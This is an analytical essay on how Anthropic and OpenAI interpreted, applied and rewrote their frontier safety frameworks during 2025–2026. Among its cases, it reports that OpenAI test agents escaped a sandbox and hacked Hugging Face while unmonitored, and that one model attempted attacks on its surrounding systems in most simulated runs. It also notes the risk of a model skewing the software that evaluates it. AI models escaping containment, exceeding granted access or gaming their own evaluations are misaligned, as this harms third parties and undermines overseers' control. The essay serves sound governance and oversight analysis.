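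Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without ASL-3 protections. In the weapon-planning trial, people using an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.7 times. That snapshot was probably less capable than the released model, so the result is weaker evidence than a trial of the finished model would have been, although Sonnet 4 also did clearly worse than Opus 4 on other tests. Staff planned more testing but did not expect it to change their conclusion.

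### Plans on paper and work in a laboratory

The weapon-planning trial measured how well people could write a plan, which is much easier than carrying one out. Anthropic describes text-based trials like this as "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and "tacit knowledge," the practical skill people gain by working in a laboratory. Experts disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. The decision on Opus 4 prompted Ho and Berg to ask, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether existing tests could support it.

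*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) later tested practical work directly, in a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The trial found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

The two trials used different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a model can greatly improve a beginner's written plan without helping much with the beginner's laboratory work. If so, the planning trial may have made Opus 4 look more dangerous than it was, and Anthropic may have added its protections earlier than it needed to.

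This result is only partly reassuring, because a trial can find no significant difference and still miss a modest benefit. The trial also tested novices, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps trained biologists, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Anthropic has kept the protections despite the result.

### Can the model replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic made the opposite decisions about automated AI research. Its policy at the time had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for models able "to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic." If a model crossed it, Anthropic would need ASL-3 security, which it already had, and would have to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misalignment to an acceptable level.

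Staff had used automated tests to rule out this threshold for earlier models, but by November 2025 those tests were becoming less useful for this. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on a set of research tasks, and a score below 0.6 would have ruled the threshold out. It also passed most of the tests in a second set. It solved 21 of 45 difficult programming problems, just short of the cutoff.

Anthropic argued that these were short, well-defined tasks and that a junior researcher's job involves much more, such as working with colleagues and staying on course for weeks. The distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic had no test for the rest of the job. It surveyed its own staff instead, and did so again for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though the two surveys differed in several ways.

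| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | 16, from a wider range of roles |
| Main question | Can the model completely automate a junior researcher? | Is it more than 50% likely that, within three months, better scaffolding and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher? |
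| Condition for ruling the threshold out | Fewer than half say yes, and the median productivity gain is below 3× | None set in advance |
| Initial answers | None thought the model had crossed the threshold | 11 said unlikely, 3 likely, and 2 already possible |
| Median productivity gain | 100% (twice the output) | 100% |

The condition for Opus 4.5 was generous, because Anthropic would still have met that part of its test if eight of the 18 people had said that the model could replace a junior researcher. None of them did, although two described it as a near-complete replacement, with caveats.

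The Opus 4.6 result was less clear, since five of the 16 people gave answers suggesting that the model was at or near the threshold. Anthropic contacted all five, some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent with this. For example, some thought the model could not handle week-long tasks even with human help, though a replacement researcher would have to handle them. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become a drop-in replacement within three months.

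Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers pointed toward danger. Checking surprising answers is reasonable, but this follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction. Some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the question, or might have changed their minds if asked to reconsider.

METR found more problems with the survey, which Anthropic had relied on in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five never directly answered the main question after the follow-up. METR thought it would be more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly.

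The answer options were also too coarse. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, they would all have chosen that option. The result would have looked like unanimous agreement that this was unlikely, even though a 40% chance is far too high to dismiss.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. It opened by telling staff that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months." METR considered the framing, the small sample and the selective follow-up minor problems. It saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people, though it had read only summaries of the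 follow-up conversations. It was more concerned about whether staff could answer accurately, because its own experiments with programmers had made it doubt people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. It agreed largely because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. Anthropic did not have that record of public use when it made its decision.

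Another weakness was that Anthropic's staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that was testing it and to analyze the results. A misaligned model could use this access to make itself look safer or less capable. Anthropic disclosed this and judged that the risk was not significant, having found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals of its own. The commentator Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the forecaster Peter Wildeford objected to this practice and to the "flimsy" case that the model had not crossed the threshold.

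### The sabotage risk reports

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like." It placed the model in a "gray zone" and thought it highly likely that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

Anthropic responded by making less depend on this judgment. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. "Sabotage" here means harm that comes largely from the model's own actions rather than from people misusing it. Each report would meet the standard that the policy set for models over the AI R&D-4 threshold, so Anthropic would do the required safety analysis even if it wrongly concluded that a model was under the threshold.

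Anthropic (2025) had already tried this with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which its own Alignment Stress Testing team and METR reviewed. The report on Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, a few days after the model's release. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* argues that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible."

This is a good way to handle a threshold that nobody can measure well, and it works best when the extra safeguards are easy to add, as a written report is. Staff no longer have to decide whether a model could replace a researcher, but they still have to judge whether the model might sabotage their work and whether they would notice.

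Anthropic soon replaced the AI R&D-4 threshold with the threshold about doubling the rate of AI progress, in the version of its policy that took effect on February 24.

### The higher biology threshold

Anthropic also had a higher threshold for biology, which originally covered models that could substantially help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons. In an uplift trial of Opus 4.5, people with PhD-level expertise tried to write a full laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of more than 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, would be an important warning. Opus 4.5 came close to the first mark, with an uplift of 1.97 times, and the protocols averaged 5.8 critical failures.

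Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the threshold, though the case was "less clear" than it would have liked. It said a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable, so even a model that reached the warning marks might not help a weapons program much. It also said it might change the marks later.

For its next model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the mark from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8 after more analysis and discussions with experts, which makes it harder for a model to set off the warning. The new system card gives no mark for uplift in this trial. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, too many to set off the warning under either failure mark. The groups had three days instead of four, so the two models are hard to compare.

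There is a good argument for the new mark, because the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, published the same month, gives some reason to doubt that better written protocols lead to working results. But Anthropic loosened its original mark after one model came close to a warning and before it tested the next. Even if the experts' reasons were sound, a mark does little to constrain staff who can move it between rounds of testing.

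Other evidence for Opus 4.6 was also hard to interpret. Most automated biology tests had become too easy to help show that the model was below the threshold. In a separate trial with 20 molecular biologists, those using the model scored about twice as high as those without it, but the graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would look for both a significant difference between the groups and at least some complete successes. It again decided that the model was below the threshold, but warned that the margin was narrowing.

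In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote the higher threshold to cover models that can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. Some decisions that year relied on comparisons with other models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, that model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares it with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Comparing models saves work, but any mistake in assessing the stronger model carries over to the weaker one.

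*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic was treating the new model as having reached the lower biology threshold. That probably placed little extra burden on the company, since it had been running the matching protections for more than a year.

In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. If it had decided otherwise, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) would have required it to extend its protections to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, and share with policymakers its recommendations for detecting and responding to them. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the verdict but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic has worried about the opposite problem, a "frog-boiling effect"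 in which many small improvements carry a model over a threshold without anyone noticing.

### Which verdicts deserve more trust?

Staff need less proof for a precautionary verdict, like the one on Opus 4. They only have to show that they cannot rule out the danger, and if the model turns out not to have crossed the threshold, the company has applied some safeguards it did not need. OpenAI reasoned similarly about Astra and cyberattacks.

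Showing that a model has *not* crossed a threshold is harder than showing that it has, and it gets harder as models improve. Once a model passes the tests designed to rule a threshold out, staff have to explain why it still falls short, and much of that explanation will rest on the judgement of people with a stake in the result. The staff surveyed about Opus 4.6 also knew what their answers would be used for.

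None of this shows that Anthropic got a verdict wrong. METR accepted its conclusion about Opus 4.6, and Mowshowitz accepted its conclusion about Mythos 5.2. But the same process might also clear a model that had crossed the threshold. Much of what outsiders know about the weaknesses in these decisions comes from Anthropic's own system cards.

Anthropic has applied the "cannot rule it out" standard most readily where it already had the required protections or was about to have them. It has ruled out the thresholds that would have required something new. An innocent explanation is that models reach lower thresholds first and companies build protections in that order. The sabotage risk reports also count in Anthropic's favor, because it did the extra work although no verdict required it. The published evidence cannot show how Anthropic would decide a close case in which caution meant a long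 delay.

Some problems with the staff surveys are easy to fix. METR recommends larger samples, neutral wording, and either adding a "very unlikely" option for probabilities below 1% or letting respondents give any percentage. Anthropic could also decide before each survey what result would change its mind, as it did for Opus 4.5. It could also follow up with people who gave reassuring answers as well as those who did not.

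## What happens when a company and its critics read the same rule differently?

METR found fault with some of Anthropic's evidence but accepted its conclusion. OpenAI's cybersecurity decisions in 2026 led to open disagreement. Critics first accused the company of skipping safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required, and later argued that one of its models had crossed the framework's highest threshold. Both disputes were about the wording of a public document, but most of the facts needed to settle them were internal to OpenAI.

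### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as reaching its High threshold for cybersecurity. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model to reach the target scores on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI considers those scores necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and it applied the rating because it could not rule High out.

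A High rating in cybersecurity calls for protections against misuse by customers, which OpenAI had spent months preparing. The framework also mentions safeguards against misalignment. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal use of a High model needed these safeguards. It had meant to require them only when a model has High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could act on its own for long.

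The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, which California's SB 53 requires it to follow. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied and said the group had misread the text. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me."

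The rule is one row of a table in the framework. In condensed form, it looks like this:

| Capability threshold | Associated risk | Safeguard guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks | People launch many more attacks. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, models that can get around OpenAI's own controls could undermine its handling of every other risk | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |

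The critics take the third column as it stands. It requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment and does not mention autonomy.

OpenAI reads the safeguards in this row as responses to the risks listed beside them. The framework calls its guidelines "risk-specific," and the only risk in the row that involves a misaligned model depends on autonomy. On this reading, a model that cannot act alone for long cannot cause that harm, so the safeguards would have nothing to prevent. Elsewhere, the framework lists a misalignment safeguards report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, which also suggests that the safeguards are tied to that capability.

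OpenAI's reading is a sensible account of the rule's purpose, but it fits the text less well than the critics' reading. The misalignment safeguards already have one condition, "large-scale internal deployment," and OpenAI could have added autonomy as another. An appendix is a bigger problem for OpenAI's reading. It lists the arguments OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with misalignment, and the first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability." That option would be pointless if the requirement covered only models with long-range autonomy, since none of them could lack autonomy. It makes sense if the requirement covers every model rated High in cybersecurity and it is up to OpenAI to show that a particular model cannot act alone. OpenAI describes the appendix as illustrative, so it supports the critics' reading of the text but does not prove what the company intended.

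The two readings differ less in practice than the argument suggests. Under either one, OpenAI could go ahead without further misalignment safeguards if the model lacked autonomy. The burden of proof differs, because the critics' reading requires OpenAI to show that the model lacks autonomy, while OpenAI's reading requires nothing until someone finds that the model has it.

### Could GPT-5.3-Codex act alone?

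OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no set threshold for it. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests models on computer tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on these tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

Some outside evidence supports OpenAI. The security company Irregular gave the model realistic attacks with many stages, and the model completed none of them. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that the model often made partial progress but lost track of its reasoning between stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. The framework's definition is also demanding, because it requires a model to be able to carry out a severe attack from beginning to end, deceiving people along the way if necessary.

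Other results suggest the opposite. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, the model solved 80% of the scenarios, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI attributed its progress partly to "improved long-horizon autonomy." The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

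GPT-5.3-Codex probably lacked the autonomy that the framework describes. But OpenAI used two standards of proof in one system card. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, and as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, argued that the first standard should have applied to both. Under that standard, OpenAI would have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

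OpenAI did not have the safeguards for internal use ready. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it admitted that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on those safeguards. It therefore applied a stricter standard of proof where it had prepared than where it had not. Anthropic's record is similar, since it has been most willing to say that it could not rule out a model reaching a threshold when it already had the protections in place.

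OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the ambiguity, the weak tests and the limits of its monitoring. The critics built much of their case on these admissions, and Mowshowitz conceded that a penalty would partly punish OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about missing them. Still, the company announced its interpretation in the same document that announced the model depending on it. It promised to clarify the wording in a future version, but in September it was still using the text from April 2025.

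California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but the office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models working as agents, which can take actions on a computer by themselves. The agents got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the agents included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had recently released and rated High, and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. The research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had left off the protections in its customers' versions to measure the models' full abilities.

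Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the core of the attack to July 8 through 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI received an internal alert on July 19 and found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

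The incident revived the February dispute. The agents had worked for days without human direction, so OpenAI could hardly say again that its models lacked long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. OpenAI could still argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment," a reading the text allows. But the clause describes the danger that a model might get around OpenAI's own controls, which is what happened, and that danger is the same whether staff call the activity a test or a deployment.

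OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company's monitors were not running on these tests, although they covered many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said at a briefing in August that nobody was monitoring the research model because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI has since estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

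Pachocki's explanation is a real example of the weakness that Collman and colleagues described in safety frameworks, where a model that crosses a threshold unnoticed gets no extra protection. This is harder to avoid during testing, because staff have to choose the protections for a test before they know how capable the model is. A cautious company would therefore assume that the model has crossed the threshold until the test is over.

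Staff also had some warning. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not grasp what this meant and allowed the tests to resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI now says some of them should have prompted an earlier response.

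### Had the research model reached Critical?

A Critical rating would have required OpenAI to halt further development. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish. A "zero-day exploit" is a way of using a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The table explains the main phrases.

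| Phrase in the definition | Reasons to think the model met it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **First way** | | |
| "functional zero-day exploits" | The agents found and used several | None of substance |
| "of all severity levels" | They gained full control of at least one Hugging Face server | The phrase may require flaws of every grade, including the most severe |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | They broke into systems at two companies, and the framework names OpenAI's infrastructure as a dangerous target | Two companies may not be "many," and a platform for AI models is not a power grid |
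| "without human intervention" | No human directed the attack | None of substance |
| **Second way** | | |
| "end-to-end novel strategies" | They planned and carried out the attack themselves, using newly discovered flaws | Many agents contributed, so no single one did it all |
| "against hardened targets" | They escaped a "highly isolated" environment and entered another company's live systems | "Hardened" has no definition, and the agents also used login details that were exposed online |
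| "only a high level desired goal" | Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face | The test did instruct them to look for complex ways to hack software |

The phrase "all severity levels" received the most attention. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), Johnston said that on a plain reading the models had reached Critical. But he acknowledged that the phrase might require a more serious class of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control over the core of an operating system. Full control of a server does not prove that such a flaw was involved, since an attacker can sometimes gain it by combining several lesser flaws.

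However, that phrase appears only in the first condition, and a model needs to meet only one of them. The second condition was the stronger basis for the critics' case. Most of the doubt about it concerns the word "hardened." The High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, so Critical presumably means tougher ones, but OpenAI has not published a way to tell them apart.

A reader could reasonably conclude from the public evidence that the research model had met the second condition, and could not easily rule it out. In February, OpenAI had treated that kind of doubt as enough to apply a High rating.

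OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had reached Critical. It said it would take its findings to the SAG and the board's Safety and Security Committee under the framework. On August 7, it repeated that GPT-5.6 Sol was High. In its August 26 account, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and described the research model in detail, but did not say whether the model was Critical. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted that model and cut off researchers' access, so work on it stopped regardless of its rating. But a Critical rating would also have publicly committed the company to its strictest rules and raised the question of what to do about other models of similar ability.

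### Astra and the meaning of "halt"

OpenAI handled its next major model, Astra, more openly. On the night of August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day. Astra had played no part in the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework requires. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

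On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the Critical level. The table compares the framework's rules for that level with what OpenAI did.

| What the framework says | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Models at Critical, or on course to reach it, need extra safeguards during development | Tightened security and began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools on August 7 |
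| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for Critical | Paused Astra work that fell short of its new requirements and continued the rest; held back its largest training run until August 28 |
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced a rewrite on August 18, but released Astra under the old version |
| Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Announced on September 1 that they did, and released Astra two days later |

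Whether OpenAI complied with the second rule depends largely on the word "specified." To end a halt, the company has to specify which standards would be good enough, which it could do in an afternoon. (Applying safeguards during development is a separate requirement.) OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra and its stricter controls on the same day, so on a lenient reading, it never had to halt anything, and its pauses went beyond what the rule required. A stricter reader would expect a written standard for Critical, comparable to the framework's detailed appendix on High. OpenAI described its new controls in blog posts but had not added such a standard to the framework when Astra came out.

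The timing of the designation also matters, because a company that decides when a threshold applies also decides when its obligations begin. For more than three weeks, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical. If it had treated that doubt as it did in February, the instruction to halt would have applied from the first day. Instead, OpenAI made the formal designation four days after the largest training run had restarted. By then the new requirements were in place, and OpenAI could argue that it no longer had to stop. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the designation for this reason, and it did spend those weeks collecting more results.

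The slowdown was still substantial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. On August 18, a significant number of other projects were still waiting for safer facilities. Monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by roughly 20%.

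The framework's role in this is harder to determine. The two-week pause was a response to the July attack on Hugging Face, not to the finding about Astra, and OpenAI might have done less without the attack. CEO Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, whom Mowshowitz quotes, that OpenAI was slowing training because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment." The framework's cybersecurity thresholds are based on what a model can do, so misalignment alone would not have triggered a pause under them.

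### What the Astra decision reveals about the earlier ones

OpenAI's evidence about Astra gives some idea of how the company interprets its definition. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks, including one that gave it full control of the operating system. It also scored perfectly on a public test of exploiting known flaws.

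These results fit Johnston's guess that the first condition might call for an especially serious kind of flaw. They also suggest that OpenAI does not take "many" very literally, since the detailed examples it published concern one browser and one operating system. OpenAI explained the rating in terms of the first condition and did not say whether Astra also met the second. If a few strong examples are enough for Astra, OpenAI should explain publicly why a successful attack on a real company was not enough for the research model. There may be a good reason, for example that Hugging Face's systems were much easier to break into than the browser.

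In another test, OpenAI simulated the July evaluation in a setting where a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual protections, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Sol was rated High, not Critical, so a High model can pose the kind of internal danger that the misalignment safeguards are meant to address, at least when staff turn off other protections. This supports the critics' view in the February dispute that OpenAI should have had those safeguards in place early, though it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

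On misuse by outsiders, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. About one in twelve attempts still got past the model, though other safeguards might have caught them. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that these limits also hinder legitimate security work.

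### Who could demand an answer?

Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but OpenAI's framework has no such principle. OpenAI's leadership applies the rules the company wrote, so it can choose the reading it prefers when a rule is unclear. The board can overrule that choice, but outsiders might not learn whether it had considered doing so.

The critics had almost none of the evidence they needed. In February, OpenAI held the autonomy test results and the internal judgements based on them. In August, it decided who could test Astra. In July, however, the agents attacked another company, which kept its own records and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's systems, the public might have learned about the incident much later, or not at all. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. After OpenAI's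 disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI eventually published a technical report and let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the models' behavior. The critical review *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* objected that OpenAI's report contained essentially none of its employees' reasoning. That omission matters for the dispute over Critical because, although records of the agents' actions can show how capable they were, only records of staff discussions can show whether anyone had asked if the research model was Critical, and what they concluded.

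Government officials had more power than the watchdogs, but they raised different issues. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in 14 other states told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, of earlier incidents and of any internal concerns about testing. They warned that a court could impose penalties if OpenAI destroyed those records. They also demanded that OpenAI stop testing its models' advanced hacking abilities until it could show that it could do so safely. Taken literally, this demand would have blocked much of the testing OpenAI uses to determine whether a model is Critical.

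In their letter, the officials asked OpenAI to keep records that might show whether the research model had reached that threshold, which made it harder for the company to discard them. They did not ask OpenAI to hand over the records or to say whether the model had reached the threshold.

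## What stops a company from changing the rules when they become costly?

A company that dislikes what a rule requires can rewrite the rule instead of looking for a convenient interpretation. Anthropic and OpenAI both call their frameworks living documents, and they have good reasons to keep revising them, since some early rules turned out to be mistakes. But the same freedom lets a company drop a rule just as following it becomes a burden.

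### Who can amend a framework

Anthropic and OpenAI each describe how they change their own rules.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes changes | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified |
| Who advises | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The board | The CEO or the CEO's designate, whom the board can overrule |
| Public notice | New text and a record of changes, by the day they take effect | No general promise |

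Nobody outside the leadership and board of either company can block a change. Anthropic has to consult the LTBT, but it doesn't have to follow or publish the LTBT's advice. Anthropic can also release a new version on the day that version takes effect, so the public may hear of a change too late to object.

OpenAI can change its legal compliance document about as easily. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company plans to update the document as its processes and legal duties change. Leaders such as the head of safety systems and the general counsel can propose changes, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

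A small amendment from May 2025 shows why advance notice matters. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard defined which attackers the company had to be able to keep from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On May 14, Anthropic amended the standard to exclude employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The change may have been sensible, because those employees are the hardest to defend against. But outsiders had almost no time to ask whether Anthropic changed the standard because it was flawed or because the company was about to fall short of it.

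Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), rejects the idea that the company can revise the policy whenever it likes. He started pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, a year before it took effect. His objection is fair for a complete rewrite, but smaller changes have come quickly. Of the nine versions that Anthropic had published by July 2026, five took effect between February 24 and July 8 of that year.

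### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 mostly affects what Anthropic promises to do about future, more dangerous models.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | No general promise; delays only in certain competitive situations |
| Stopping governments from stealing a model | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
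| Misalignment risk from automated AI research | An affirmative case that the risk is acceptable, once a model can replace a junior researcher | A "strong argument," recommended for the whole industry, at a higher threshold |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still promised, whatever rivals do |
| Public reporting | Reports tied to particular models | Also regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

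The change in the first row caused most of the controversy. Now that the old wording is gone, GovAI finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to keep its remaining promises.

The old promise always had an exception, however. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened this exception in a footnote to the next version, which said it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

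GovAI describes the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead.

The security row refers to a scale from RAND, an American research organization. Security Level 4 on that scale would protect a model's weights against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic still thinks developers of the most capable models should reach roughly that level, but it no longer promises to do so on its own.

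The change to the automated research threshold came at a convenient time, two weeks after Anthropic warned that models would probably cross the old one soon. It also ended the requirement for an affirmative case, which had to conclude that the risk was acceptable. In Anthropic's defense, its sabotage risk reports met the same standard, and its new Risk Reports cover much of the same ground. But in a Risk Report, Anthropic only has to describe the risk and explain why it is going ahead, even if it can't conclude that the risk is acceptable.

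Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with cyberattacks, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. GovAI found no explanation for the removals and guessed that Anthropic now considered these dangers unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Dropping cyberattacks looks worse in hindsight, because Anthropic and OpenAI models broke into real systems during tests that year.

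In return, Anthropic added the Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it grades itself on. One goal is for automated attacks on its own safeguards to find more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program do. Another is to keep a central record of all its critical development work and use AI to search it for signs of misconduct by staff or other AI systems. Anthropic says these goals are not "hard commitments." It may lower them, though it promises to "strive to avoid" doing so merely because it has fallen short. It also promised external review of some Risk Reports.

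### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on every leading developer, so one company cannot keep it low by itself. If Anthropic paused until it could protect its models against theft by governments, while its rivals carried on, the world would still get dangerous models from the companies with the weakest protections. Anthropic would also fall behind and lose much of its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems or to influence other developers. It argues that a pause by one careful company could therefore make everyone less safe.

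Anthropic's original plan for keeping its rules in place relied on other companies and governments. It expected that when a model crossed an important threshold, the evidence would persuade them to act too. That mostly did not happen. Test results were too ambiguous to prove that a model was dangerous, and governments were more interested in competitiveness. The safeguards required at the highest levels also looked impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND had concluded that its top level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

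Anthropic had left its higher safety levels largely undefined, so it would have been easier to define them leniently than to change its promise. It decided that this would violate the spirit of the policy, and that it was more honest to change the promise openly before having to meet it.

Karnofsky adds that the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgement. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no realistic way to have the required protections ready by then without a pause that might last years, or something equally drastic. Concluding that a model had crossed such a threshold would therefore have meant calling for a near shutdown, so staff had a strong reason to conclude that it had not. Anthropic's record is consistent with this worry, since it has ruled out the thresholds that would have required new measures.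 A company may be more willing to admit that a risk is high if doing so doesn't force it to stop.

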